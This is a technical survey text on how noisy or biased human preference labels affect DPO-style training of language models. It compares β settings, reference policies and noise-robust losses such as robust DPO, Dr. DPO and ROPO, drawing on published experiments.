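The simplest fault is a random flip, where a labeller clicks on the wrong answer by mistake and could have done the same on any other pair. Disagreement on close pairs is different, because careful labellers will split when two answers are almost equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward gap of 0.4, about 40% of labels go to the slightly worse answer without anyone making a mistake.

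Systematic bias pushes labels in a consistent direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists labellers who mistake length for helpfulness, who prefer a fluent wrong answer, or whose standards drift over time. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a data set built on UltraFeedback. The prompt asked for only a single number from 1 to 14. The answer marked as preferred began with the correct number, 13, then added a long series of invented problems and solutions, many of them wrong. One such label could be an accident or a sign of a judge biased towards long answers, and only a pattern across many pairs would show which.

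Some labels may record no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) draws on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Labellers asked whether a text is harmful may likewise make up a view on the spot. When the researchers removed the least consistent labellers from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency leaned in one direction, so averaging had not cancelled it out.

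Preference training with a poor reference gives bad results even when every label is right, so a poor reference can be mistaken for a labelling fault.

### Measured noise rates

Nobody has the true labels, so researchers measure noise as disagreement with some other judgement that they trust more. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected rates from earlier work, including these:

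| Source of the labels | Data | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | MT-Bench chat questions | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench chat questions | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Reddit summaries | 22% |
| AI judges | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues | 28–30% |
| Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety comparisons | 36–37% |

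For Reddit summaries, these rates are about what we would expect from honest disagreement, since the researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with each other on only 73% of pairs of summaries.

Other methods give very different estimates. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in Anthropic's dialogues and 47.8% in SHP, a set of Reddit replies. The high figures may be overestimates, because the method treats each answer separately, and one answer often doesn't show whether it beat another. The method may also miss errors in the datasets with low figures, since a judge that always rewards length is consistent and its labels would look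 clean.

*RLTHF* (2025) also tested Anthropic's dialogues experimentally. It reversed the 25% of labels that a trained model disagreed with, and DPO's win rate against the SFT model rose from 51.0% to 55.7%. Reversing 20% of the labels on Reddit summaries raised it only from 59.4% to 60.2%. Both results suggest that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real noise between 5% and 20%, lower than nearly all the figures in the table. A noise rate of 20% to 30% is a reasonable assumption for ordinary human comparisons, and close pairs account for much of it.

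### What flips do to the ideal policy

Suppose many people label the same pair, and a share q of the labels favour y_w. Write Δ for the change in margin that training produces, m − m_ref. The average DPO loss on the pair is

−q · log σ(βΔ) − (1 − q) · log σ(−βΔ)

Its derivative with respect to Δ is β · ( σ(βΔ) − q ), which is zero when σ(βΔ) equals q. The ideal change in margin, which agrees with the optimum that Chen and colleagues derived, is therefore

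Δ = logit(q)/β, where logit(q) = log( q/(1 − q) )

If a share p of people truly prefer y_w and each label flips with probability ε, the observed rate is

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

With p at 0.9 and 20% of labels flipped, q is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. At β = 0.1, the ideal change falls from 22 nats to 10.5. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.21 with clean labels would have the same effect on this pair. The table gives the ideal change in nats for other cases, also at β = 0.1.

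| True preference rate | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 10.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 21.1 | 13.5 | 4.0 |

Flipped labels weaken clear preferences the most. At a flip rate of 20%, a near-unanimous preference changes the policy 71% less than it would with correct labels, and a narrow one 41% less. At a flip rate of 40%, preference rates of 0.90 and 0.99 change the policy by almost the same amount. This matters for safety data, where the clearest cases are often the important ones.

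Random flips do not reverse the direction of the change, however. Rearranging the formula for q gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

so the majority keeps its side as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. Systematic bias has no such limit. Suppose 90% of people prefer the shorter of two answers on its merits, but 45% of all judgements simply go to the longer one. The shorter answer then wins only 0.9 × 0.55 = 49.5% of the time, and the ideal policy moves slightly towards the worse answer. More labels from the same source make that wrong result more certain, and a larger β only makes the movement smaller.

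When labellers disagree more on close pairs, keeping the same balance between true reward and divergence requires a smaller β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes the chance q that a labeller picks y_w as σ(gap/s), where gap is the difference in reward and s measures how noisy labellers are. If λ is the desired weight on the KL penalty, the matching coefficient in the DPO loss is β = λ/s. If labellers discriminate half as sharply, s doubles and logit(q) halves for every pair, so halving β restores the original change in the policy.

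### A single flipped pair

The calculation above assumes many labels per pair, but most data sets have only one. If that label is flipped, DPO treats the worse answer as unanimously preferred and keeps widening the margin in its favour at any β.

Other pairs limit the damage from a wrong label. Training changes parameters that all answers share, so a correct label on one pair also moves the margins of similar pairs. Suppose a group of pairs is so alike that training must change all their margins by the same amount, 20% of the labels are flipped, and β is 0.1. As the correct labels raise the margins, the weights on correctly labelled pairs shrink and the weights on flipped pairs grow. The two sides balance when the change reaches log(4)/0.1, or 13.9 nats. Each correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.2 and each flipped pair a weight of 0.8, so the flipped fifth of the data accounts for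 half of the total push.

DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the policy orders worse than the reference does, and mislabelled pairs end up in that group. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) identifies this as a weakness. A larger β strengthens the effect. When a flipped pair's margin is 10 nats below the reference margin, its weight is 0.52 at β = 0.01 and 0.73 at β = 0.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a large β can make updates more sensitive to noisy labels. A large β still keeps the policy closer to the reference, because the balance point is also closer.

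This balance does not form if the model can distinguish the flipped pairs from the rest. It can then fit each wrong label separately by memorising the pair, and longer training allows more memorisation.

### The reference as a prior

In the formula for the optimal policy, the reference acts as a prior and the labels act as evidence, which suggests that a good reference should reduce the effect of bad labels. It does this in two ways, but both offer only limited protection.

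The first way the reference protects against wrong labels is by setting the starting point. The final margin is the reference margin plus the change from training, so a reference that favours the truly better answer by 30 nats still favours it by 8 after a 22-nat push in the wrong direction. At β = 0.01, the same label would push the margin by 220 nats, and the reference margin would make little difference.

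The second is through the weights on individual pairs. At the first step, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, regardless of which response the reference favours. With a loss on raw margins, −log σ(βm), the weight depends on the margin m. At β = 1, a pair with a margin of −3 gets a weight of 0.95 and a pair with a margin of +3 gets 0.05. The first pair gets about 20 times the weight of the second because the model gives its rejected response the higher probability. If the label is wrong, the raw-margin loss therefore gives extra weight to an error that DPO would weight like any other pair. The difference shrinks as β falls, and at β = 0.01 the ratio is only 1.03.

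Both effects help only if the reference tends to be right when it disagrees with a label, but the usual reference ranks just 44% of pairs correctly. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a reference with that accuracy is right and the label wrong on 0.44 × 0.2 = 8.8% of pairs, while the reverse is true on 0.56 × 0.8 = 44.8%. So when the two disagree, the label is wrong only 16% of the time, slightly less than the 20% rate across all pairs. The reference would need an accuracy above 80% for the label to be more likely than the reference to be wrong when they disagree.

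This calculation assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, which can overstate how much the reference helps. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues train one on the preferred answers, so any flipped label adds a worse answer to its training data. The reference is then trained on some of the same errors it is meant to guard against. Hybrid-DPO, which ignores the reference whenever it gives the rejected answer the higher probability, is a reasonable thing to try in that case.

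How the margin on a pair changes from the reference to the policy tells us more about whether the label is wrong than the reference's own ranking does. When a label is flipped, training on similar pairs pulls the policy's margin below the reference's. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses this gap during training as evidence that a label is flipped or that the pair is a tie.

### Experiments with deliberate noise

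Gao, Alon and Metzler ran the most systematic test of how noise affects DPO. They fine-tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. They then had the fine-tuned model write eight answers to each prompt and grouped the answers into four pairs. A reward model with 11 billion parameters supplied the "true" labels. They corrupted the labels by flipping them at random, drawing them with Bradley–Terry probabilities, or adding normally distributed errors to the rewards.

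Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the SFT model by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points of noise could lower it by 20 to 30. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45% noise, but training became harmful when the labels were completely random. The three kinds of noise tested did not differ significantly in their effect at a given rate. But none of them favoured a particular style of answer, so the experiment did not test systematic bias, which theory suggests is the worst kind.

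Two other experiments show a similar tolerance for moderate noise. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, a 2024 paper on graded labels, DPO's win rate against Google's PaLM 2-L on a planning task fell only from 63.6% to 61.5% as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues at β = 0.1 and measured how often the implicit reward ranked test pairs correctly:

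| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked correctly | 63.6% | 62.3% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 55.2% |

With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the data set's preferred answers 49.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% without added flips. But the original labels already contained errors. If a quarter of them were wrong, flipping 40% of all labels would make 45% wrong. The test labels presumably contain similar errors, so even a perfect model would score only about 75%.

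In a separate experiment on film reviews, Wu, Xie and colleagues found that flipping labels also slowed the growth of the KL divergence over one pass through the data. The formula for the ideal change predicts this. A low divergence can therefore be a sign of contradictory labels, so it does not show that training is going well.

### Whether a larger β helps

Gao, Alon and Metzler found that raising β generally did not reduce the harm from noise. A larger β sometimes made the results worse on the summaries with random flips or Bradley–Terry noise. More dropout, a standard way to limit overfitting by switching off parts of the network at random, also did significant damage. The formula explains the result for β, because noise already reduces the ideal change on every pair and a larger β reduces it further, whether the label is correct or flipped.

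Removing doubtful pairs worked better in their experiments. Dropping pairs whose two answers had similar true rewards consistently improved results for Bradley–Terry noise and for errors in the rewards, even though the best thresholds removed more than half of the data. It didn't help with random flips, because these are no more common on such pairs. However, the filter used the true reward model, which isn't available in practice, so a real filter would work less well.

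Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, report what looks like the opposite result for β. They trained a small Qwen model on sums it had solved in all eight attempts, then tested it on harder ones. Every answer in the training data was therefore correct, and the model itself judged which of its answers were best and worst. Its rankings agreed only weakly with those of a much larger Qwen model (average rank correlation 0.15).

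| Training | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63% | 51.5% |
| SFT on correct answers | 14.62% | 51.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.06% | 26.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 6.50% | 31.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 8.75% | 38.0% |
| DPO, β = 2 | 12.81% | 52.0% |
| DPO, β = 5 | 13.56% | 53.0% |

At the conventional β of 0.1, DPO halved the model's accuracy. A β of 5 gave the best result, but it was still below SFT's. At that setting, the weight on a pair falls to 0.1 once its margin has changed by 0.44 nats over the whole answer, so the best run stopped learning from each pair almost at once.

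Hiss and colleagues suggest that noisy labels are the likely reason for needing such a strong anchor, but their sweep cannot establish this because it has no runs with better labels. Another of their results suggests that label quality is only part of the explanation. When they ranked answers by how confident the model had been in writing them, the rankings agreed much better with those of the larger model (a correlation of 0.44), but the best DPO result rose only to 13.91%. A more likely reason for the strong anchor is that the two answers in each pair were both correct and probably much alike. Razin and colleagues found that DPO on similar answers can make even the preferred one less likely, and a strong anchor would limit this whatever the quality of the labels.

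Labels did matter on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DPO with labels from the larger model raised accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5%. With random labels, accuracy was almost unchanged at 67.7%, so a well-tuned run can avoid losing accuracy to worthless labels by learning almost nothing from them.

The two studies also started from different values of β. Gao, Alon and Metzler used a default of 0.5, at which DPO was already improving their model, so raising β mainly limited useful learning. Hiss and colleagues started at 0.1, where training was destroying the model's ability to add, and raising β mainly prevented that damage. Both results are consistent with performance rising and then falling as β grows.

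The peak of that curve moves for reasons unrelated to noise. In *GAW-PO* (2026), ordinary DPO's average score over 11 benchmarks was highest at a β of about 0.02 and fell rapidly at lower values. In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which tests models on a number puzzle, DPO needed a larger β to remain stable, and even then did worse than SFT on unfamiliar problems. Wrong labels are an unlikely reason, because a program can check the puzzle's answers.

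Kruzhilov notes that with plain gradient descent, β also scales the size of each step, so a very small β can leave the policy close to the reference because it barely trains. In one sweep, the final divergence rose from 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but almost vanished at still smaller values. Optimisers such as AdamW, which Hiss and colleagues used, hide most of this effect except when β is very small. In a sweep with a fixed learning rate, slow training can therefore look like a strong anchor to the reference.

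Testing whether β protects against wrong labels requires varying β and the noise rate together. The experiments that come closest to this, by Gao, Alon and Metzler and by Wu, Xie and colleagues, found no value of β that made up for heavy label flipping.

### When the reference is at fault

A smaller β works better when the reference is poor. Wu, Xie and colleagues mixed rejected answers from Anthropic's dialogues into the SFT data and left the preference pairs unchanged. The more rejected answers the SFT data contained, the lower the best β was. In a second experiment, on film reviews, a β of 0.01 did better than 0.1 when all the added data was low-quality.

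They explain this with a formula for the β that corresponds to a given KL allowance η:

β = √( V/(2η) )

Here V is the variance of the reward over the reference's answers. A policy that starts from a bad reference must move further and so needs a larger η. Moving four times as far requires half the β. Liu and colleagues saw the same relationship when a stronger reference raised their best β to 1.

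With 40% of preference labels flipped, no smaller β that the researchers tried brought performance back to the level of clean data. The choice of β therefore depends on which data are noisy. Lowering β weakens the anchor to the reference policy, which should help if the SFT examples were bad, but if the preference labels are bad, the remedy has to deal with the labels themselves.

### How many labels it takes to outvote the noise

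Flipping a fraction ε of labels at random multiplies the margin in favour of each preferred response by 1 − 2ε. Averaging out the noise then takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is about 3 times as many at 20% flips, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. This helps explain why performance falls so steeply as the flip rate approaches 50%.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a result of this kind for a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. They consider prompts that fall into two clusters in the model's internal representation. In one cluster the correct response is a particular token, and in the other it is a different token. With N training examples, the error on new prompts stays below a small bound, with high probability, as long as the flip rate satisfies

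ε ≤ ½ − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √( (log N)/N )

where γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed and C is a constant. The bound itself shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions in the representation. With enough data and tight, well-separated clusters, a model can thus learn almost perfectly from labels that are only slightly better than chance.

The theorem assumes that labels are flipped independently, so it does not cover systematic bias. It also requires a training run short enough that the loss stays within a constant factor of its initial value. This is realistic, since developers usually stop early, and it excludes the long runs in which a model could memorise individual flipped pairs.

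Im and Li tested the prediction on statements that express or reject particular attitudes, using Llama models and flipping up to 50% of the preference labels. Models tolerated more label noise before losing accuracy when their representations of the two kinds of statement were further apart. The separation depended on the model as well as the data. An instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama separated the statements best and was the most robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model was the least robust on both attitudes tested.

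Aouad and colleagues found a similar tolerance with less artificial data. When they drew labels with Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6% of their 300,000 labels changed. Performance still grew with the number of comparisons as their theory predicted, although the fit was slightly looser. They suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons for the pattern to become clear.

A model can have low error in Im and Li's sense and still give bad answers. They count a pair as correct when the policy margin is above the reference margin, even if the policy still favours the rejected answer. Chen and colleagues show how this can happen at the exact optimum of IPO, where every margin rises by the same amount. At β = 0.1 that amount is 5 nats, so a pair that starts at −30 ends at −25. The pair counts as correct, but the model still gives the rejected answer far more probability than the preferred one.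 The theorem also concerns a choice between two single tokens. A model that writes whole answers can order every labelled pair correctly and still shift probability to bad text that appears in none of the pairs.

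## Training losses designed for wrong labels

No anchor strength makes up for heavy label flipping, so several research groups have changed the DPO loss. Some of the new losses need an estimate of the flip rate, while others use the policy's margins to set how much each label counts. Both kinds will treat some honest disagreement as error, because labels alone can't distinguish the two. If 60% of the labels on a pair favour one answer, people may be split 60 to 40, or everyone may agree and 40% of the labels may be wrong.

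### Correcting for a known flip rate

Write L(Δ) for the DPO loss on a pair, −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is again the change in margin, m − m_ref. Reversing the label turns L(Δ) into L(−Δ). Suppose each label is wrong with a known probability ε. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, a co-author of *Direct Preference Optimization*, described in 2023, mixes the two losses in proportion:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) · L(Δ) + ε · L(−Δ)

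This is a form of label smoothing, a standard technique in classification that trains a model towards, say, 80% confidence in a label instead of 100%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it, and rescale:

robust loss = [ (1 − ε) · L(Δ) − ε · L(−Δ) ] / (1 − 2ε)

They prove that the robust loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the correct label. Let Δ be the change in favour of the truly better answer. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(Δ) − εL(−Δ). With probability ε the label is wrong, which swaps Δ and −Δ, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(−Δ) − εL(Δ). The average of the two is

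(1 − ε)² L(Δ) − ε(1 − ε) L(−Δ) + ε(1 − ε) L(−Δ) − ε² L(Δ)

The middle terms cancel, leaving [ (1 − ε)² − ε² ] · L(Δ), which equals (1 − 2ε) · L(Δ). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L(Δ).

The two losses have opposite effects on a pair with many labels. If a share q of the labels favour an answer, robust DPO's ideal policy satisfies σ(βΔ) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which undoes the flips and recovers the true preference rate. Conservative DPO's ideal policy satisfies σ(βΔ) = q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε, which applies the flips a second time. In the earlier case, 90% of people prefer an answer, 20% of labels flip and β is 0.1. Ordinary DPO's ideal change is 22 nats on clean labels and 10.5 on the noisy ones. On the same noisy labels, robust DPO restores the 22 nats, while conservative DPO cuts the change to 5.9.

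### Why an unbiased loss can still drift

Most data sets have one label per pair, so the gradient on a single label matters more than the average over many. With w = σ(−βΔ) as DPO's weight on the pair, the weights under the two corrected losses are

conservative: w − ε

robust: w + ε/(1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO's weight reaches zero when Δ is logit(1 − ε)/β, which is 13.9 nats at ε = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Above that value the weight is negative, so training reduces the margin. Unlike ordinary DPO, conservative DPO therefore has a finite stopping point on a pair with only one label.

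Robust DPO's weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 at a flip rate of 20% and 2 at 40%. At 40% the weight can only vary between 2 and 3, so it barely shrinks as the policy learns. The loss on a single pair has no lower limit, because −L(−Δ) keeps falling as Δ grows. If the model can memorise a pair with a flipped label, robust DPO keeps pushing it towards the wrong response indefinitely, and more strongly than DPO would. The loss's unbiasedness does not prevent this, because it holds only on average over possible label flips, and training uses the one label that was recorded for the pair.

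The correction also makes the loss noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the variance of the robust loss, which gives a standard deviation of β|Δ| · √(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε) on one pair. At a flip rate of 40% and βΔ = 2, the standard deviation is 4.9, while the clean loss being estimated is 0.13. Large batches and short runs help to average out this noise.

Overestimating the flip rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose everyone agrees on a pair and 20% of its labels are flipped, so q is 0.8. Assuming a flip rate of 10% gives an ideal change of 19.5 nats at β = 0.1, which only partly corrects for the flips. Assuming 30% would require σ(βΔ) to equal 1.25, but σ cannot exceed 1, so the loss has no minimum and the margin grows until training stops.

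The same correction applied to a different loss avoids the drift. The proof of unbiasedness uses nothing specific to DPO, and Chowdhury and colleagues extend it to IPO, SLiC and reward models. For IPO, whose loss is (Δ − 1/(2β))², the corrected loss is lowest at

Δ = 1 / ( 2β(1 − 2ε) )

At β = 0.1 this target is 8.3 nats for a flip rate of 20%, compared with 5 for ordinary IPO. In a group of similar pairs, the correct labels pull towards +8.3 and the flipped labels towards −8.3, and they balance at exactly 5. Robust IPO is therefore unbiased and still has a finite target on every pair. At a flip rate of 40%, though, the target is 25 nats, so memorising a wrong label would do much more damage than under ordinary IPO.

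### The error bound and the first experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues also bound how much true reward the trained policy gives up compared with the optimal one. For a policy with d parameters trained on n pairs, the shortfall is of the order of

( 1/(1 − 2ε) ) · √(d/n)

The first factor, which accounts for the flipped labels, is 1.7 at a flip rate of 20%, 5 at 40% and 10 at 45%. Matching the accuracy of clean data therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, as with simple averaging. The bound holds for log-linear policies, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, and it requires the SFT policy's answers to cover those features well. It also contains a term that scales roughly as e^β/β, so it is uninformative when the anchor is very weak or very strong.

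Their main experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and the researchers flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. DPO on the noisy labels reached 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The correction also helped reinforcement learning against a separate reward model trained on the flipped labels, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

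These conditions suit the method. The flips were random, the researchers knew their rate, and they had removed pairs with close rewards, so there was almost no genuine disagreement that could be mistaken for error. Training made only 1.6 passes over the data, which gave the model little opportunity to memorise wrong labels.

On Anthropic's dialogues, where the true rate of wrong labels is unknown, an ε of 0.1 worked best among the values tried, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the improvement in win rate over the SFT model was 51.2% for robust DPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. The best ε is well below most estimates of noise in these dialogues, as one would expect if many of the "wrong" labels are honest disagreement and if overestimating the rate does more harm than underestimating it.

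### Reducing the weight of contradicted pairs

When the flip rate is unknown, the policy's margins offer some evidence about individual labels. DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose margins have moved against the label, and flipped pairs tend to be among them. Wu, Xie and colleagues reverse this tendency with a loss they call Dr. DPO (distributionally robustifying DPO):

loss = −β′ · log( average of exp( −L(Δ)/β′ ) )

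The average is over the preference pairs, and β′ is a separate setting from β. The gradient on each pair is DPO's gradient multiplied by exp(−L(Δ)/β′) and divided by the average of that quantity over the data, so pairs with a high loss count for less. If the data consisted of two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, their multipliers would be 1.42 and 0.58 at β′ = 1, and about 2 and almost 0 at β′ = 0.1. As β′ grows, the loss approaches ordinary DPO.

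Among all reweightings of the data within a certain KL divergence of the original, the formula selects the one under which the labels agree best with the policy. This is more optimistic than optimising for the worst case, which is how the researchers describe it.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, reach a similar result by another route. They add to the DPO loss a second term, σ(−βΔ), which is the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the opposite label:

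loss = ( 4α/(1 + α)² ) · [ L(Δ) + α · σ(−βΔ) ]

In the main experiments, α is 14, so the second term dominates. Random label flips do not change which policy minimises this term. Reversing a label turns σ(−βΔ) into 1 − σ(−βΔ), so with a flip rate of ε the average becomes ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(−βΔ). If ε is below one half, this average is lowest wherever σ(−βΔ) is lowest, so training does not require an estimate of ε.

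At its default β′ of 1, Dr. DPO's loss is −log of the average of σ(βΔ), because exp(−L(Δ)) equals σ(βΔ). Minimising this loss over the whole data set is the same as minimising the average of ROPO's second term. Both therefore tolerate random flips in theory, but they share the drawback that their ideal policy goes as far as it can towards whichever answer the majority prefers. With clean labels and a 60% majority, DPO at β = 0.1 stops after 4.1 nats, whereas ROPO's second term and Dr. DPO have no stopping point, even with unlimited labels. Their tolerance of noise comes partly from removing the limit that the reference places on narrow preferences. The share of the DPO loss that ROPO keeps restores some of that limit.

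The table compares the weight each loss places on a pair, with ε = 0.2 for the two corrected losses, α = 14 for ROPO, and β′ = 1 and an average σ(βΔ) of 0.5 for Dr. DPO.

| Loss | Margin has moved against the label (βΔ = −3) | No change (βΔ = 0) | Margin has moved with the label (βΔ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Robust DPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
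| Dr. DPO | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| ROPO | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Wu, Xie and colleagues compared four of these losses in their Pythia experiment on Anthropic's dialogues. The table gives the implicit reward's accuracy on test pairs and the win rate against the data set's preferred answers.

| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
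| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Conservative DPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy at both noise levels, but it still loses 7.4 points when 40% of labels are flipped, almost as much as DPO's 8.4. Most of its advantage is already present on the original data. The win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO's rises by five points at the 40% flip rate, which no theory of label noise predicts. Robust DPO's win rate rises too, so differences of a few points in these columns mean little. IPO, which has no correction for flipped labels, ranked 61.5% of pairs correctly at a flip rate of 30%, slightly ahead of robust DPO's 60.6%.

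### Discarding and replacing pairs

ROPO goes further than reweighting. After each round of training it removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For every discarded prompt the model then writes new answers, which the method pairs with the original two on the assumption that the originals are better, and it keeps the new pair with the lowest loss. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against an older OpenAI model:

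| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Conservative DPO | 76.3% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| Robust DPO | 87.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| ROPO's loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Full ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

The paper calls filtering the most effective part, but when 40% of labels are flipped, the loss alone adds 3.7 points to DPO's score and filtering adds another 1.7. Without added flips, the loss alone scores slightly below DPO. Conservative DPO scores far below every other method in the table, which fits the calculation that it further weakens preferences that noise has already weakened.

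On Reddit summaries, the full ROPO method won 78% to 79% of comparisons with Llama 2 at every noise level, while DPO's win rate fell from 57% to 35% as noise increased. ROPO had a large lead even when no labels were deliberately flipped, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that the original labels contain many errors. The lead could also come from ROPO's training on new answers from the current policy, which DPO did not have. Such answers can help even when every label is correct.

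### When correct pairs lose their weight

A high loss can mean that the label is wrong, or that the label is correct and the model has not learned the pair yet. In Liang and colleagues' test on Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs in the fifth of the data with the highest ROPO loss were flipped, so 40% of the pairs removed by filtering out that fifth would be clean. Only about 34% of the fifth with the highest DPO loss was flipped. DPO loss is a poor basis for filtering because it reliably separates flipped pairs from correct ones only when the policy is already close to its optimum. For example, if 30% of labels flip and 60% of people agree with each correct label, the policy's predicted preference rates must be within four percentage points of the optimal ones.

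Systematic errors harm these methods much more than random ones. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained the same Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues, but flipped labels according to answer length so that the data favoured shorter answers, and then measured accuracy on the test set. Geometric Anchor is their own method.

| Labels flipped by length | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
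|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| Geometric Anchor | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO performed worse than DPO and ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, probably because a bias towards short answers is easy to learn. Once the policy has learned it, the pairs that contradict it are the correctly labelled ones in which the longer answer is better. Their loss rises, and Dr. DPO gives them less weight, where DPO would give them more, so training does less to correct the bias.

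The same mechanism could weaken safety training. If most pairs in a mixed data set favour the more compliant answer and a few favour a refusal, learning from the majority may lower the margins on the refusal pairs. At βΔ = −3, DPO would give a refusal pair a weight of 0.95, while Dr. DPO would give it about 0.09, even though its label is right. The experiments on Anthropic's dialogues do not show whether this happens, because they report a single accuracy or win rate for the data set and do not measure refusals. Anyone using these losses on safety data should check the weights on refusal pairs separately, or exempt labels that experts have verified.

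### Testing how stable a pair's margin is

Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization, the method that Cho, Kim and Kim propose, weights pairs by a different signal. For each batch it moves the policy's weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the batch's average margin fastest. It then measures how far the margin of each pair falls. The loss on a pair is

loss = −log σ( βΓ − γ )

where Γ is the fall in the pair's margin and γ is a fixed constant. Margins are averages per token, as in SimPO, and training treats the shifted model as frozen. The weight on a pair is proportional to σ(γ − βΓ). With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, it is 0.62 for a pair whose margin does not move and 0.18 for one whose margin falls by 1 nat per token.

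The loss has no SFT reference. Its "anchor" is the shifted copy of the current policy, which moves at every step. Each pair's weight depends on how sensitive its margin is, not on how large the margin has become. A pair with a stable margin therefore keeps its weight however far the policy has moved, so only the learning rate and the length of the run limit drift.

Flipped pairs did receive less weight, but the difference was modest. With 20% of labels flipped at random, flipped pairs had on average 16.9% less weight than clean pairs at the end of the first pass through the data. Of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30% were flipped. It's also not obvious why flipped pairs receive less weight at all. To a first approximation, Γ is the size of a pair's gradient times its alignment with the gradient of the whole batch. Flipping a label reverses the pair's gradient, which should make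 it less aligned with a mostly correct batch, reducing Γ and so raising the pair's weight.

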